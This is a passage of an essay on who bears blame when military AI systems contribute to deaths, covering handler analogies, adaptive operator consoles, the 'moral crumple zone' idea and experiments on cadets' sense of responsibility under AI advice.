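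Wood acknowledges that machines differ from dogs. One fault can spread through a network to many weapons at once. Machines fail because of bad data or enemy jamming, not fear, so handlers have to look for different signs. Handlers may also grow too attached to a machine. Wood cites a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot. Wood only sketches the proposal and reports no trial of it.

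The comparison with dogs does not always justify blaming the handler. Oimann describes how Sebastian Köhler uses police dogs to argue that some harms are nobody's fault. If everyone took proper care and the dog still bit the wrong person, Köhler would call it an accident. Wood's proposal gives good reason to blame a handler who ignored a warning sign, but much less reason to blame one who did everything right.

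### When the machine is learning about its handler

Dogs also learn about their handlers, but an update can change every console overnight. An operator who spent weeks learning when a console fails may know little about how it will behave after the next profile update.

Learning from the handler can also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors a month and its handler notices 80 of them. The machine learns from each rejection and eventually stops making 60 of those 80. It learns nothing from the 20 errors the handler misses, because the handler accepts them. It now makes 40 errors a month, and the handler notices 20. The handler is as alert as before but catches half of the errors instead of four-fifths.

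The handler is right to feel that the machine now makes fewer mistakes. But the same 20 errors, which match the handler's blind spots, still get through every month. Wood's proposal relies on gut feeling, which does not help catch them. Test cases with known answers, or a second person with different blind spots, could expose these errors.

The proposal could still work if the army treated the profile as part of what the handler trains. Handlers would see their own profiles, practise with each important update and be able to refuse it. Wood's view that handlers should have a say in retraining supports this. These steps would take time, and some handlers would reject accurate but unflattering records, so an instructor might have to settle disputes. A handler can fairly be held responsible only for a version they have had a chance to learn. Whoever installs an update without telling the handler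 should be held responsible for what it changes.

### The person who absorbs the blame

Naming one soldier as the handler also gives everyone else a convenient person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what went wrong.

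*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) applies the idea of a crumple zone to soldiers. Militaries like to distinguish "good apples", who do their best under pressure, from "bad apples", who knowingly break the rules. Devitt suggests there may also be "cooked" apples, sane and rational soldiers who become the crumple zone in a complex information environment.

Past American cases only partly fit Elish's argument. The United States penalised nobody over the Vincennes and apparently nobody over the Patriot shootdowns, and those it penalised over Kunduz included a general.

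An operator with a recorded weakness may be more likely to be blamed. The drone operator who was slow to notice warnings at the edge of the screen acted on almost all of them when the console also played a tone, so the army chose the operator for a busy post. Suppose the tone fails one night and the operator misses a warning at the edge of the screen that civilians have entered the area. An investigator then opens the operator's profile and reads that this person often misses such warnings.

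The profile seems to explain the deaths, but it also shows why the army relied on the tone, and the tone may have led the operator to check the edge of the screen less often. If nobody told the operator that the tone had failed, the operator had no reason to check more often. In that case, most of the blame should go to anyone who knew about the weakness and carelessly left the tone as the only protection, with no alarm if it failed.

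The operator would deserve more blame if they had muted the tone because it was annoying, or had noticed the fault and told nobody, since they would have known about the danger and could have acted on it. Having a weakness does not in itself make an operator blameworthy, and an operator who reported a weakness should not be worse off than one who hid it.

### How responsible do operators feel?

Operators' own sense of responsibility may differ from the blame they deserve. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Adriana Salatino and colleagues asked military cadets to play drone operators and decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets did this without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in morally difficult scenarios, and they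 reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one.

The researchers also used an implicit measure of the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing something oneself. The measure rose in the morally difficult scenarios. This result compares types of scenario, so it does not show that AI strengthened the cadets' sense of agency.

In a separate experiment for *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants again decided whether to launch drone attacks, with and without AI advice, within either 15 seconds or four. They attacked in 96% of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it was clearly wrong and 60% where the choice was morally difficult. After seeing the outcome of each decision, they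 rated their responsibility from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible).

The average responsibility rating was 69.11 with AI and 75.22 without it. Time pressure had a smaller effect, with averages of 70.82 at four seconds and 73.26 at 15 seconds. Both differences were statistically significant, but the drop with AI was only about 3% of the scale's length, and participants still felt strongly responsible. The paper reports no effect of AI on how often they attacked.

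People's sense of responsibility may change once they see that an AI's advice is bad. In *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers did a task with an AI whose suggestions were sometimes obviously wrong. The AI made them more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable advice, and time pressure did not increase this effect. They also felt less responsible with the AI, but seemed to adjust that feeling when its recommendations were wrong. An operator whose console hides the AI's mistakes would have no reason to adjust.

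None of the papers on these experiments describes an AI that adapted to the individual. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers, criticises most earlier research for using brief encounters and dilemmas with only two options. The Belgian tasks also made participants choose between attacking and not attacking, whereas a real operator might be able to wait for another image.

Feeling less responsible does not make a person less responsible. A reckless driver who feels no guilt is still to blame. Otherwise, an army could make its soldiers blameless by giving them reassuring software. The ratings may still reflect a real reduction in responsibility, since having only four seconds to decide is a legitimate excuse. But we cannot tell from the ratings whether a cadet correctly recognised the AI's influence or used it as an excuse, because that depends on what the cadet knew and could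 have done. A weaker sense of responsibility could also make operators check less carefully, though the experiments did not test this.

Other people's anger isn't a reliable guide to blame either. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that the debate about machines repeats an older one about the role of attitudes such as resentment in judging responsibility. The relatives have every reason to be angry, but whether B is the right target depends on whether B disregarded the family's safety.

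### Who judged, and who knew?

Adaptation can make it harder to establish who is to blame. If a console gives less weight to an operator's reports, words its advice to suit that operator and holds back messages when the operator is busy, then the operator's decision depends partly on the console's estimate of them. Afterwards, perhaps nobody can say what the operator would have decided alone. Someone may well deserve blame even if nobody can show who.

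The same console could record what B saw and what the commander knew. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a hypothetical drone that assesses soldiers' mental state and adjusts its messages to them. The drone might also record a commander's decision to disregard its guidance and report this to headquarters. Such a record would help to show who knew what. But according to the article, the commander has less agency if ignoring the drone has consequences. A commander who expects a reprimand for every refusal may stop refusing, so the record could make blaming the commander less fair by reducing their control over the decision. The army could reduce this pressure by keeping such records sealed unless someone dies.

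Even a complete record would not settle who deserves blame. Oimann objects to purely technical solutions because they can identify only who caused what. B fired, the commander set the threshold and the engineers designed the profile, so all of them helped to cause the deaths. To decide whether any of them did wrong, the relatives would need to know what each should have done. An army can make this clearer in advance by naming who must check that profiles are current and who must tell operators about changes.

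If the records showed that the commander approved a 14-hour shift despite knowing that operator profiles are slow to reflect fatigue, the commander would deserve more blame than B. If nobody in the army knew, blame would depend on whether someone should have found out. An army could hardly claim that it did not expect operators to get tired if it bought the machine to make up for human weakness.
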